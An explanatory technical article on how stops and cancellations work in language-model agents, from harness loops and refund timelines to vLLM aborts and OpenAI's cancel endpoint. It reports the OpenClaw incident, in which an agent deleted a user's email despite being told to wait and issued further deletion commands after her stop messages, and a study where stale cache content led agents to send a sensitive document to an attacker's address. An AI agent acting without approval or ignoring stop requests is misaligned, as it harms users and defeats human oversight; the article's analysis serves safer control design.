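# Stopping a language-model agent in the middle of a run

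## How an agent run works and where a stop can land

A language-model agent is software that works through a task by alternating between having a language model write text and having a program around the model carry out the actions that the text requests, such as editing a file, querying a database or sending an email. Many coding assistants and customer-service agents work this way. People stop them partway because the agent has misread the task, is running up a bill or is about to delete the wrong folder. Stopping a chatbot that only writes text does little more than end the text, but an agent may already have sent a request to a bank by the time someone presses the button. What happens to that request depends on which part of the system the stop reaches, and when.

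### The agent loop

The *harness* is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other harnesses follow much the same cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's message. It sends the prompt to an inference server, the machine that runs the model. The model generates output one token (a short unit of text) at a time, and the server streams the tokens back while generation continues.

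Some outputs are answers to the user. Others contain a *tool call*, which is structured text that gives a function's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. In Bolin's example, the function is a command-line shell and the argument is a command to print the file README.md. At this stage nothing has happened on the user's computer, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The harness reads the call, runs the function and adds the output to the conversation as a *tool result* under the same identifier. Then it sends the conversation back to the server, and the model generates again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

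A *turn* is one generation plus the tool calls it requests, and a *run* is one execution of the agent on a task. Vendors use these terms differently, and Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

Codex sends the full history with every request and doesn't rely on server-side memory, so the conversation record is the model's only account of what it just did. Joshi (2026) built a desktop harness and tested ten others by hand, and states in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that in every harness, each call the model issues must have exactly one result, matched by the call's identifier. A stop can break this rule by leaving an *unanswered tool call*, a call in the record with no result. Harnesses commonly repair this by writing in a substitute result.

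### Three places where work happens

During a run, work happens in the inference server, the harness, and the tool. The tool may be a function on the same computer or a service that another company operates. These are separate programs, often on separate machines. A stop signal goes to one of them and reaches the others only if somebody wrote code to pass it on.

A stop at the inference server ends the generation. In the plain loop, the server is idle for this run while a tool is working, so a stop that arrives then has no generation to end, and the tool carries on. Generation and tool calls can also overlap. Joshi says it is common for read-only calls to start before the model has finished its output. A stop at the harness prevents the next pass through the loop, but a request already sent to a payment company is on that company's computers. If the stop reaches only the tool, the harness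 receives a failed call and the loop continues, so the model may retry the call or try another method.

A stop button may do little by itself. When a user of Slack, the workplace chat service, clicks the button beside a working agent, Slack sends a notice to the app that operates the agent. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the app should then end the work in progress and confirm this to the user. If the developer has not subscribed to these notices, the user sees a loading indicator instead of a stop button.

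The boundaries between the three places also vary by product. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before any response comes back. The harness cannot intervene between those searches.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) compares agents with escalators, process plants and railways. Perez attributes the regulatory difficulty to this division of control, because stopping one part can leave the activity going in another. Joshi's own harness is a small technical example. It passed the test of its central rule, that no new tool or request starts after a stop, but failed the wider checklist item, which requires a stop to hold everywhere.

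### Cancelling, pausing and redirecting

*Canceling* a run means ending it with no intention of continuing. *Pausing* a run means suspending it so that it can continue later, usually after a person has decided something. To allow this, the system has to save a copy of the run's state, often called a checkpoint. *Redirecting* a run means continuing it with new instructions.

Anthropic's *Session event stream* distinguishes between pauses and interrupts in the company's hosted service for agents. A session pauses when a tool call needs a person's approval and resumes when the answer arrives. An interrupt ends the current turn, and a developer can redirect the agent by following it with a new message. The interrupt cuts off a half-generated response at once, but it may take effect only after a delay if the agent is in the middle of a tool call. An interrupted turn ends with the same stated reason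 as a turn that finished normally, so a program must also check the stream for the separate interrupt event to distinguish them.

GitHub lets developers redirect its Copilot agent without ending the turn, which it calls steering. The harness holds the new message and inserts it before the next request to the model. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* recommends steering when an agent is about to make a mistake, because the message arrives before the agent makes the mistake. The page also says that if the agent has already committed to a tool call, steering takes effect only after the call completes. A message telling the agent not to refund an order is therefore too late if the refund call is already in progress.

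### Asking code to stop, and forcing it

Inside any one program, a stop works either by request or by force. Most modern software uses requests, an approach called *cooperative cancellation*. Microsoft's *Cancellation in Managed Threads* describes a version in which the caller gives each operation a token and can later mark the token as cancelled. The operation has to check the token and end itself, so code that never checks runs to completion. Microsoft (2012) also distinguishes cancelling an operation from ceasing to wait for it, which lets the caller move on while the operation continues.

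Forced termination stops code at whatever point it has reached. Java once let one thread of a program forcibly stop another. Doing so released every lock the stopped thread held, so other threads could read data it had only half changed. The corruption might not show itself until hours or days later, according to OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024). Killing a whole process discards its memory too, but it leaves half-written files behind and can't recall requests already sent over the network.

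### One refund, five moments

Suppose a shop asks its agent to refund an $80 order and email the customer. The agent has a refund tool, which sends a request to a payment company, and an email tool. In this illustrative timeline, the harness sends its first request to the model at second 0.

| Seconds | What is happening | Where the $80 is | Record if a stop lands here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.0 | The model's opening text streams in | With the shop | Part of a sentence, or nothing |
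| 2.0–3.0 | The arguments of the refund call stream in | With the shop | A fragment of a call, or nothing |
| 3.0–3.2 | The call is complete; the harness checks permissions | With the shop | A complete call, no result |
| 3.2–3.9 | The harness has sent the request; the payment company is processing it | With the shop, for now | A complete call, no result |
| 3.9–4.4 | The refund has gone through; the confirmation is on its way back | With the customer | A complete call, no result |

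The harness records the result at 4.4 seconds, and the model doesn't write the email until the next turn. A stop at any of the five moments therefore leaves the customer without an email, even if the customer has already received the money.

The important time in the table is 3.9 seconds, the *commit point*. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines this as the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw an effect by itself. An *effect* is a change outside the conversation. Khan's examples are an email handed off for delivery and the request that captures a payment. Computation before the commit point does not count as an effect. The shop could charge the customer $80 again afterwards, but that would be a second transaction.

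A stop at 1.5 seconds, while text is streaming, only leaves a sentence unfinished. That sentence may already promise the refund, and if the harness keeps it, the record will contain a stated intention but no action.

At 2.5 seconds the harness holds part of a tool call. Anthropic's streaming format delivers the arguments as pieces of JSON, a standard notation for structured data, which the harness can join and parse once an end marker arrives. If the stream breaks off first, the harness can continue from the text before the call, but it cannot partially recover the call itself. Running the fragment is dangerous because a parser that tolerates missing brackets could turn one ending at "amount": 8 into a refund of $8. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, which covers a faster mode that skips validation, warns developers that they may receive partial or invalid JSON. Joshi lists running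 a half-written call among the failures to test for, and found a related failure in the Crewroom harness, which stored a reply as complete when the stream had closed without a stated reason.

At 3.1 seconds the model has finished writing the call, but the harness has not executed it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this gap. It collects the calls that the model proposes, checks each one against a permission policy, asks a person for approval where the policy requires it, and only then executes the calls that passed. This is the last point at which a stop is certain to prevent the refund, provided that the harness checks for a stop before executing. The coding-agent runtime in *Sema Code* (2026) does this check. If it finds a stop, it skips the tool and writes a placeholder marking every pending call as cancelled, which is accurate at 3.1 seconds because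 the refund call has not run.

By 3.6 seconds, the refund request has already been sent, so a stop at that point has to cancel it. The payment company may offer no way to do that, or the cancellation may arrive after 3.9 seconds. If the harness only closes the connection, it gives up the reply but may not withdraw the request. A refund that then goes through is a *late effect*, one that lands after the user has seen the word "cancelled". Khan argues that operators reasonably expect this not to happen, and states the expectation as a rule: once the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

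By 4.1 seconds the money has moved, so a stop can no longer prevent the transfer. Stopping then also makes the harness drop the only message that would have confirmed the transfer.

Yet the record at 4.1 seconds can match the record at 3.6 seconds exactly. Both contain the model's sentence and a refund call for $80 with its identifier, but no result. If the harness fills the gap with a note that the user cancelled the call, it writes the same note both times. Better logging helps only partly. Joshi wants every side effect logged before it runs, and such a log separates the stop at 3.1 seconds, which has no start entry, from the later ones. It cannot separate 3.6 from 4.1, because they differ only on the payment company's computers. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for agents in companies, reaches a similar conclusion about crashes. A lost response can mean that nothing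 happened, or that the action happened and its acknowledgement was lost. The system therefore reports such an action as "Unknown" and changes this to "Committed" only on matching evidence.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) models a request to change something as having a hidden outcome *s*, which is *absent*, *committed*, *late*, *partial* or *duplicated*. Two outcomes *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for a response *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and every lookup made before the effect becomes visible returns the same answer under both. In the refund case, *o* is silence, and a lookup at 3.8 seconds shows no refund whether the request has failed or is about to succeed.

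If the person or model that picks up the task next repeats the call without checking, the customer may receive $160, unless the payment company refuses a second refund on the same order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking first and retrying only if the effect is missing, and reports significantly fewer duplicate effects in every setting tested. The check is worth having, but it fails when the first refund is late. Someone could look at 3.8 seconds, find no refund and send another request, only for the first to go through at 3.9 seconds. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* states as a proposition that checking alone cannot guarantee a single execution when effects can land late. Repeating the request under the same *idempotency key*, an identifier by which the receiver performs a request only once, does guarantee it, provided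 the receiver honours the key and returns the original outcome to repeats.

That remedy suits someone who still wants the refund. A person who pressed Stop to prevent it cannot resend the request to find out what happened, because resending may cause the refund. They have to ask the payment company for the status, and "no refund found" is conclusive only once the original request can no longer take effect.

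## OpenClaw and Antigravity: a stop typed as a message

In the refund timeline, a stop reaches the harness as soon as someone asks for it. But people who direct an agent through a chat window often type "stop", and the harness may treat that like any other message. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this problem in February 2026 while an agent was deleting her email.

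### The inbox incident

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can manage a user's email and calendar. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and wrote to it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to".

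This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent started deleting without asking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent's side of the chat shows shell commands for deleting email in bulk. Futurism's *Safety Last* places one of these commands, which had a comment about looping until everything old was gone, after the 6:02 message.

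Yue ended the run at the Mac mini. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

It is unclear how much email she lost. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targeted email from before February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep.

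Yue blamed *compaction*, in which a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for new text. She wrote that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Ahmed reports that she also admitted to a "rookie mistake".

Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but it explains less well why they continued, because compaction mainly removes older text and her demands to stop were the newest text in the chat. Both of her safeguards, the instruction to wait and the demands to stop, were messages to the model. A harness that held every delete command until she approved it would have kept doing so after compaction.

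### What the code shows, and what remains a guess

OpenClaw already had a stop command. Its harness aborted a run when it received a message consisting only of "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces. "Stop" alone would therefore have aborted the run, but the harness treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation. The old list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that replaced it.

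| Time | Yue's message | Matches the old list | Matches the list in release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The developers added two of Yue's phrases word for word. A test in the same code change still checked that "do not do that" did not match, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list it as a stop phrase too. The release came out within days of her post. Neither the code change nor the release notes mention her, but judging by the wording, her post almost certainly prompted them.

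Yue's posts don't give her OpenClaw version or queue setting, so what happened to her messages after they failed to match can only be inferred. In January 2026 OpenClaw's default was a mode called "collect", in which the harness holds messages that arrive during a run and delivers them together after the run ends. If Yue had kept that default, the model would not have received any of her messages while it was deleting her email.

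The screenshot fits this explanation. Willison mentions no reply to her opening question, and at least one new command followed a demand to stop. But a model that read her messages and carried on could have produced the same record. Futurism assumes this happened when it describes the agent as "blowing her off". The agent's later apology ("I violated it") doesn't settle the question either, because the model wrote it in reply to a message that had just described the violation.

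### From the queue to the model

OpenClaw has since changed its default. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness now tries to pass a new message into the active run. As with GitHub's steering, the message waits for any tool call already running to finish. Suppose the model has requested five deletions in one turn, and the user types "please leave the rest alone" while the second is running. That message is not on the list of stop phrases, so its effect depends on the queue mode.

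| Mode | Deletions done before the model reads the message | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, with calls run one at a time | 2 | The harness skips the other three, and the model decides what to do |
| Steer, with calls run in parallel | 5, because they start together | The model decides what to do |
| Followup or collect | 5, plus any that the run requests later | The model reads the message in a new turn |
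| Interrupt | 1, and possibly the second | The harness aborts the run and starts on the new message |

The harness gives the model a substitute result for each skipped call, indicating that the tool did not run. If a new message arrives while the model is still writing the five calls, a harness that runs them one at a time still executes the first deletion before it checks for messages. OpenClaw does this to avoid discarding a new plan before any of it has run.

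Even if a stop message arrives quickly, the model still has to interpret it. Yue's "Do not do that" referred to whatever she could see on her phone at 6:01. A model that reads it three commands later may take "that" to mean the latest command and try another way of clearing the inbox. It may also give the message less weight than the original task. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

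### Antigravity: a message that could not get in

In Yue's case, the chat gave no sign that her messages might be waiting. In 2026, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu described a more visible failure in Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The user's post on Google's developer forum, *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, reported that there was no working stop button while the agent ran a terminal command. When the user typed a request to stop, Antigravity showed the message "Executor has not processed the previous input yet" and held the request as pending. Until the command finished or timed out, the user could not stop it or send anything else.

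Someone replying on the forum advised closing and restarting the whole application, which would kill the agent's processes, or waiting for a timeout, which they said was 30 seconds by default. If neither worked, the user could delete the agent's saved state.

This is one user's report on one Linux machine, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was. But the responder accepted that manual interrupts were "failing to propagate", which suggests that Antigravity had an interrupt and its signal was not reaching the running tool. Restarting carries the usual risk of a forced stop, since one of the commands in the report writes a file and could be cut off partway.

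### Signals that the harness acts on itself

A *control signal* is an instruction that the harness carries out without involving the model. OpenClaw's "/stop" command, for example, aborts the current run, clears the messages queued behind it and stops any subagents (helper agents that the run has started). The user types it into the same chat box as any other message, but the harness recognizes it, so the model doesn't have to interpret it.

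OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists many more stop phrases than were recognized before Yue's post, including "halt" and phrases in several other languages, but it still omits "Stop deleting my email". A rule that aborted the run on any message beginning with "stop" would catch that sentence, but it would also catch "stop the web server and restart it". A button avoids this problem because it has no wording to interpret.

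Control signals also differ in what they stop. According to the same help page, users who want to end a background process started by OpenClaw's shell tool should ask the agent to run a kill command, so this stop depends on the model again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one key combination that cancels the current generation and another that kills background subagents. According to Anthropic, users must press the second combination twice within three seconds.

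In the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot agent, if the user has queued follow-up prompts, pressing Escape clears them but leaves the current operation running, according to GitHub. Someone who queues the word "stop", sees nothing happen and presses Escape could therefore delete the request to stop while the agent keeps working. Ctrl+C stops everything at once.

Automatic stops can fail too. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that a training run at OpenAI did not stop automatically as expected in September 2026, and that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after an alert.

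### The Claude Agent SDK's interrupt

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has separate functions for sending a message and for interrupting the agent. The interrupt requires *streaming input*, a mode that keeps the session open so the application can send more messages while the agent works. It doesn't work in a single-shot call, which takes one prompt and ends once Claude has answered.

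In the TypeScript version, the developer supplies the prompt as a generator, a function that provides messages one at a time, and calls `interrupt()` on the object that runs the session. In Python, the developer calls it on a client object. The current response then stops partway through, and the session stays open. In Anthropic's example, a program asks for a long essay, interrupts three seconds after the session starts and sends a second message, which Claude answers normally.

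The interrupted response is labeled `error_during_execution`, and the second is labeled `success`. The label alone therefore shows that the first response didn't finish normally, which isn't the case in Anthropic's hosted agent service.

The interrupt ends the response but doesn't clear queued messages. A message sent during tool calls normally reaches Claude after those calls finish. If the application interrupts before Claude has read it, Anthropic confirms that Claude still receives it after the interrupted response ends. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, adds "delete the January files as well" while it works, and then presses a stop button that calls `interrupt()`. The tidying stops, but Claude then receives the message about the January files and may start deleting them.

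Newer versions of the software return a receipt that lets a developer catch this. HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt*, which documents a version of the SDK for the Elixir programming language, says the receipt's `still_queued` field lists the identifiers of user messages that survived the interrupt and will run unless the application cancels them. The list also includes messages that have already left the queue for the next turn but that the interrupt can't yet reach. Anthropic's page on streaming input confirms that unread messages survive but doesn't describe the receipt.

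An empty `still_queued` list doesn't always mean the queue is empty. Older versions acknowledge an interrupt without sending details, and the Elixir library turns that into a receipt with an empty list. It does the same when the details are missing or malformed. According to HexDocs, developers should therefore check whether the installed version supports receipts. Versions with this support report `interrupt_receipt_v1` at the start of a session.

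OpenClaw's "/stop" clears the queue, while Anthropic's interrupt preserves it. Keeping the queue helps a user who has typed a correction and interrupts so that Claude will read it sooner, but clearing it is better for a user who wants all the work to end. A developer who wants a stop button that ends all the work in the Claude Agent SDK has to read the receipt and cancel every message on it. Otherwise, the next response may begin after the button ends the current one.

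## vLLM: aborting generation on the inference server

When a harness interrupts the model, the inference server has to stop generating too. Many companies keep their servers' code private, but vLLM, a widely used inference server, is open source, so anyone can read how it handles a stop. vLLM uses the word *abort* for cancelling a request, which is one call to the model. An agent normally makes a new request each turn.

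### Steps and the key-value cache

vLLM handles a request in two phases. During *prefill* it processes the prompt, and during *decode* it generates the output one token at a time. In both phases the model computes numbers called keys and values for each token, and it needs those of all the earlier tokens to produce the next one. The server stores them in GPU memory, in the *key-value cache*, to avoid computing them again for every new token. As *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains, servers also keep them after a request ends. A later request that opens with the same text, called a shared *prefix*, can then skip that part of prefill. Agents benefit a lot from this, because a harness like Codex sends the whole history every time and most of each prompt repeats the last one.

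The GPU works in steps. For each step, vLLM's scheduler chooses which requests to include and how many tokens of each to process. A request in decode usually gets one token per step, while a request in prefill can get thousands. Prefill steps therefore take much longer, which affects how quickly an abort can take effect.

### From the client to the GPU

A client can abort a request by closing its connection. For a non-streaming request, vLLM generates the response in one task while another task listens for a disconnect. When either task finishes, vLLM cancels the other. For a streaming request, the code that sends the stream also listens for a disconnect.

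Operators can also abort requests by identifier, or abort everything in progress, without closing any connections. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes the endpoint for this, which is available only in the server's developer mode. The page covers training, where an operator may need to halt generation while updating the model's weights. vLLM can also pause generation for this purpose by aborting current requests and returning their partial output, letting them finish, or freezing them to resume later. Hosted services such as OpenAI's have their own cancel endpoints.

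A client's disconnect doesn't always reach vLLM. Clients often connect through a proxy, and if the proxy keeps its own connection to the server open, vLLM continues generating. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, built a proxy that could pass disconnects on or withhold them. When it passed them on, every abort they recorded reached vLLM within half a second of the client disconnecting. Larger deployments may spread one request over several machines, and the front end then has to pass the cancellation to each of them. According to NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation*, the company's Dynamo software for such deployments does this automatically.

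When the abort arrives, the scheduler drops the request from its queue, so later steps don't include it. vLLM also deletes its record of the request on the output side, adds a final output marked "abort", and ignores anything the GPU produces for that request afterwards.

An abort is most effective while the request is still waiting. In each of Zhang and Wang's traced runs with vLLM's default step size, about 1,500 requests were aborted while waiting and never used the GPU. If the request is already running, vLLM cannot withdraw a step that it has sent to the GPU. The version they tested, 0.30.0, prepares steps ahead of time, so up to two may still run after the abort. These steps usually waste only a couple of tokens during decode, but during prefill they can waste computation on much of the prompt. With steps of up to 8,192 tokens, just over half of the prompt tokens computed for aborted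 requests were in steps already on the GPU when the abort came. Limiting steps to 2,048 tokens cut this share to about a quarter.

The unfinished step can also delay the work that follows. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured this delay at Nvidia on an older version, vLLM 0.13.0. Prefill steps of roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens took 0.7, 1.5 and 3.9 seconds to reach the next point where the server could act on an abort. In one test, a new request waited 3.21 seconds for the long-prompt request it replaced to reach that point.

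### Tokens that arrive after an abort

A client may still receive tokens after an abort, because tokens pass through several queues inside the server and an abort doesn't empty them. Across 18 trials, Zhang and colleagues counted 170 tokens that reached clients after the abort, or about nine per trial.

A harness that sends an explicit abort and keeps reading the stream can still receive these tokens, unlike a client that has hung up. If the shop's harness aborts at 2.5 seconds in the refund timeline, it has only part of the refund call, but nine tokens from the queue could be enough to complete a valid call for $80. If the harness executes calls as soon as they are complete, it will send the refund after asking the server to stop. It can prevent this by discarding everything that arrives after it sends the abort, or by waiting for the final output and executing nothing if that output is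 marked "abort".

### Freed memory and lost prefixes

An abort also frees the request's memory, usually without erasing it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server divides the key-value cache into blocks. When a request ends, the server makes any blocks that no other request is using available to new requests. Until vLLM overwrites a block, a new request can reuse its contents if the block is full and the new prompt exactly matches that block and everything before it. With blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares only its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight, because only half of the third block matches.

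vLLM overwrites the least recently used blocks first. If the user redirects an agent and the revised request arrives straight away, it will probably find most of the completed prefix still in the cache. On a busy server, other requests may have taken the memory by then. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the old and new prompts had 7,168 tokens in common. As they increased the amount of other traffic between the abort and the new request, the number of tokens vLLM could reuse fell to 6,560, then to 2,464 and finally to zero. The server then had to process the whole prompt again.

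Zhang and Wang show how much computation this can waste. They sent prompts of about 12,000 tokens, all with the same first 2,000, to a server running at 60% of its capacity. A 107-second burst then raised the load to 2.7 times capacity. Their client gave up on a request after two minutes and retried up to three times. The retries that the server started reused only the 2,000 shared tokens and none of the 10,000 or so specific to the aborted request. Requests that vLLM later aborted accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it computed. The counter that operators would normally watch left out a third to a half of the tokens computed, because vLLM adds a prompt to it only once the answer has begun.

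In Zhang and Wang's tests, aborting abandoned requests helped, but not enough. On one of the three models, when the server kept working on abandoned requests, clients received no answers to calls made in the 12 minutes after the burst. With aborts, they received answers to 13–15% of those calls, and with aborts and no retries, about 90%. The traces suggest that retries waited so long in the queue that they typically started less than half a second before their own deadline, and vLLM aborted them too when the deadline passed. The tests used synthetic prompts, one type of GPU and a client with a fixed deadline, but an agent that retries timed-out calls could get into the same loop.

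One remedy was to let the original request keep running and attach the retry to it. Clients then received every answer, although some came late. Aborting the original request immediately broke this remedy, because the retry had no running request to attach to. Waiting ten seconds before aborting made the remedy work again.

A closed connection doesn't show the server whether the user pressed Stop or the client timed out and is about to retry. Waiting ten seconds before aborting helps if the client retries, but wastes GPU time if the user pressed Stop. A separate stop signal removes the ambiguity. Zhang and Wang point out that the guidance for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, is to cancel a resumable stream only through such a signal.

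Deployments that run prefill and decode on separate servers free memory more slowly, because the prefill server has to hold the cache until the decode server has read it. vLLM's *NIXL KV Cache Lease Renewal* describes how, under the original design, several gigabytes could sit unused for up to eight minutes after the decode server crashed or disconnected. vLLM's developers have since added a lease mechanism to address this.

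Keeping too much of the cache can also be dangerous, because some applications reuse a session's cache without checking it against the new prompt. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had such an application reject part of a conversation and delete it from the transcript, but not from the cache. The deleted part named an attacker's address. In 25 of 63 test cases across seven open models, the agent then chose to send a sensitive document to that address, even though the text it had just received didn't mention it. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript prevented this in every case. vLLM's prefix cache doesn't have this flaw, because it reuses a block only when the new prompt contains the same text.

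### Replacing a request in five stages

Zhang and colleagues designed RETIRE, a modified version of vLLM, for agents that change course partway through a run. In their example, a coding agent is reading a repository to change an API (the interface that other programs use) when the user asks it to keep the API and change only the code behind it. The old plan's output should stop at once, but the work of reading the repository is still useful.

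RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number and attaches that number to its tokens, GPU steps and cache blocks. When the plan changes, the harness sends the revised prompt, and the server replaces the old version in five stages:

1. *Advance*: The server makes the new version current. From then on it refuses to deliver output from the old version, including tokens already waiting in a queue.
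2. *Fence*: The server starts no more GPU steps for the old version and makes sure that unfinished ones can no longer write to cache blocks the new version will use. Long prefill steps contain extra stopping points, so they can end early.
3. *Align*: The server finds the longest prefix that the two prompts share and that the old version had finished processing. It also checks that the model, settings and owner match.
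4. *Resume*: The new version starts from that prefix and processes only the rest of its prompt.
5. *Reclaim*: The server frees the old version's remaining memory in the background, without delaying the new one.

The fence in this list protects GPU memory. A fence on tool effects is separate and has to be placed wherever a tool accepts those effects.

Align and resume help only when a new version continues the work. A user who cancels the run still benefits from the suppressed output and the earlier stop, but there is no next request to speed up.

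The paper uses two formulas to compare the delays. An ordinary abort followed by a restart with nothing in the cache takes

`T_abort = T_tail + T_full`

where `T_tail` is the time until the old request reaches a boundary and `T_full` is the time needed to process the entire new prompt. With RETIRE the delay is

`T_versioned = T_safe + T_align + T_suffix`

where `T_safe` is the time to the nearest safe stopping point, `T_align` is the time spent matching and checking the prefix, and `T_suffix` is the time needed to process the rest of the prompt.

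Suppose, using invented numbers, that the revised prompt has 8,000 tokens and the server processes eight tokens per millisecond. The first 6,000 tokens match the old prompt, and the server has already processed them. The current GPU step would take another 400 milliseconds, but RETIRE can stop it after 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds to check the prefix.

| Method (illustrative) | Ending old work | Checking the prefix | Processing the prompt | Total |
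|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abort, nothing in the cache | 400 ms | – | 1,000 ms | 1,400 ms |
| Ordinary abort, prefix still in the cache | 400 ms | – | 250 ms | 650 ms |
| RETIRE | 100 ms | 20 ms | 250 ms | 370 ms |

### How much time it saves

The measured saving was smaller. RETIRE cut the time from the change of plan to the new version's first token by a median of 17.1%, and the median time fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. The test used prompts of 8,192 tokens, which the server processed in steps of 4,096. The old and new prompts overlapped by 90%, and the change came 1.1 seconds into prefill. Stopping the old work early saved 5.6% by itself, and inheriting the prefix saved 10.3%. The new version inherited 4,096 tokens every time, probably because only the first of the old prompt's two steps had finished.

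The baseline is a restart that reuses nothing from the cache, although vLLM can often reuse some of it. When the ordinary cache still held the whole shared prefix and the new request arrived immediately, RETIRE was 1–2% slower than vLLM without it. After other traffic had pushed the prefix out of the ordinary cache, RETIRE produced the new version's first token up to 6.87 times as fast on an Nvidia H100 GPU, measured from the end of that traffic. Measured from the change of plan, it was at most about 1.19 times as fast, because the other traffic took up most of that interval.

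RETIRE made a bigger difference when users changed their minds repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found the busiest two minutes in a month of records from a coding agent and replayed the timing of the 24 interruptions in that period with artificial prompts. Ordinary vLLM delivered about 40,000 tokens from versions that users had already replaced. Across three trials, only three of the nine final versions produced any output before the test's time limit. With RETIRE, all nine did, and the server delivered no outdated tokens. The prompts in this replay had no text in common, so the improvement came from ending old work quickly, not from reusing the cache. When nobody interrupts, RETIRE slows decode by about 1%.

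### Tool calls are out of the server's reach

RETIRE leaves tool calls to the harness. The server can withhold an outdated token because it checks each token before delivery, but it doesn't check tool calls such as a refund request, which the harness sends to the payment company.

The model has finished generating by 3.6 seconds in the refund timeline. An abort sent then does nothing because vLLM has no matching request in its queue, and the payment company continues to process the $80 refund.

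An abort can also succeed on the server but come too late to stop a tool call. Suppose the model requests the refund and the email in the same turn, and the harness executes each call as soon as the model finishes writing it. If the user presses Stop while the model is writing the email call, vLLM can end the generation and RETIRE can discard the remaining tokens. The customer won't get an email, but the harness has already sent the refund request.

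## OpenAI: cancel endpoints and dropped connections

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can't access the inference servers directly, so they depend on the stop controls in OpenAI's programming interfaces. The main interface is the Responses API, where each request produces one *response* containing the model's text and any tool calls. OpenAI's servers run some tools, such as web search, during the response. A call to a function in the developer's own code ends the response, so the shop's agent needs one response to request the refund and another to write the email. A cancellation applies to one response at a time.

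### Synchronous and background responses

With a *synchronous* request, the client keeps a connection open until the response is finished. OpenAI says the client cancels the response by closing the connection. A user whose connection drops may therefore lose a response they wanted.

If the developer sets `background` to true, OpenAI's server returns an identifier and generates the response whether or not the client stays connected. The client can check the status of this *background* response every few seconds or stream the output as it arrives. Each event in the stream has a sequence number, so a client that loses its connection after event 42 can reconnect and request the events after 42. Resuming the stream works only if the client requested streaming when it created the response. The client also has to ignore the sequence numbers on keepalive messages, because those numbers count traffic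 on the connection, not stored events.

OpenAI acknowledges that the first token takes longer to arrive in background mode than in a synchronous response. If the developer has turned storage off, OpenAI deletes the background response after roughly ten minutes, so a client that reconnects later cannot retrieve it.

In background mode, closing the connection doesn't stop the model. To end a background response early, the client has to send the response's ID to a separate cancel endpoint, which works only for background responses, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. If a developer moves an agent from synchronous to background mode but forgets to update a stop button that closes the connection, pressing it will stop text from appearing on the screen while the model keeps generating.

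A background response starts as `queued` or `in_progress` and ends as `completed`, `failed`, `incomplete` or `cancelled`. Cancelling is idempotent, so a second call has no further effect and returns the final response. A client that gets no reply to its cancel request can therefore safely send it again. It should still check the returned status, because the response may have finished just before the cancellation arrived.

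### What a cancelled response contains

A cancelled response keeps the output generated so far. In OpenAI's example, the response contains all three lines of a haiku and has the status `cancelled`, but the message inside it still has the status `in_progress`. A program that waits for every message to finish would wait forever. The token usage field is empty.

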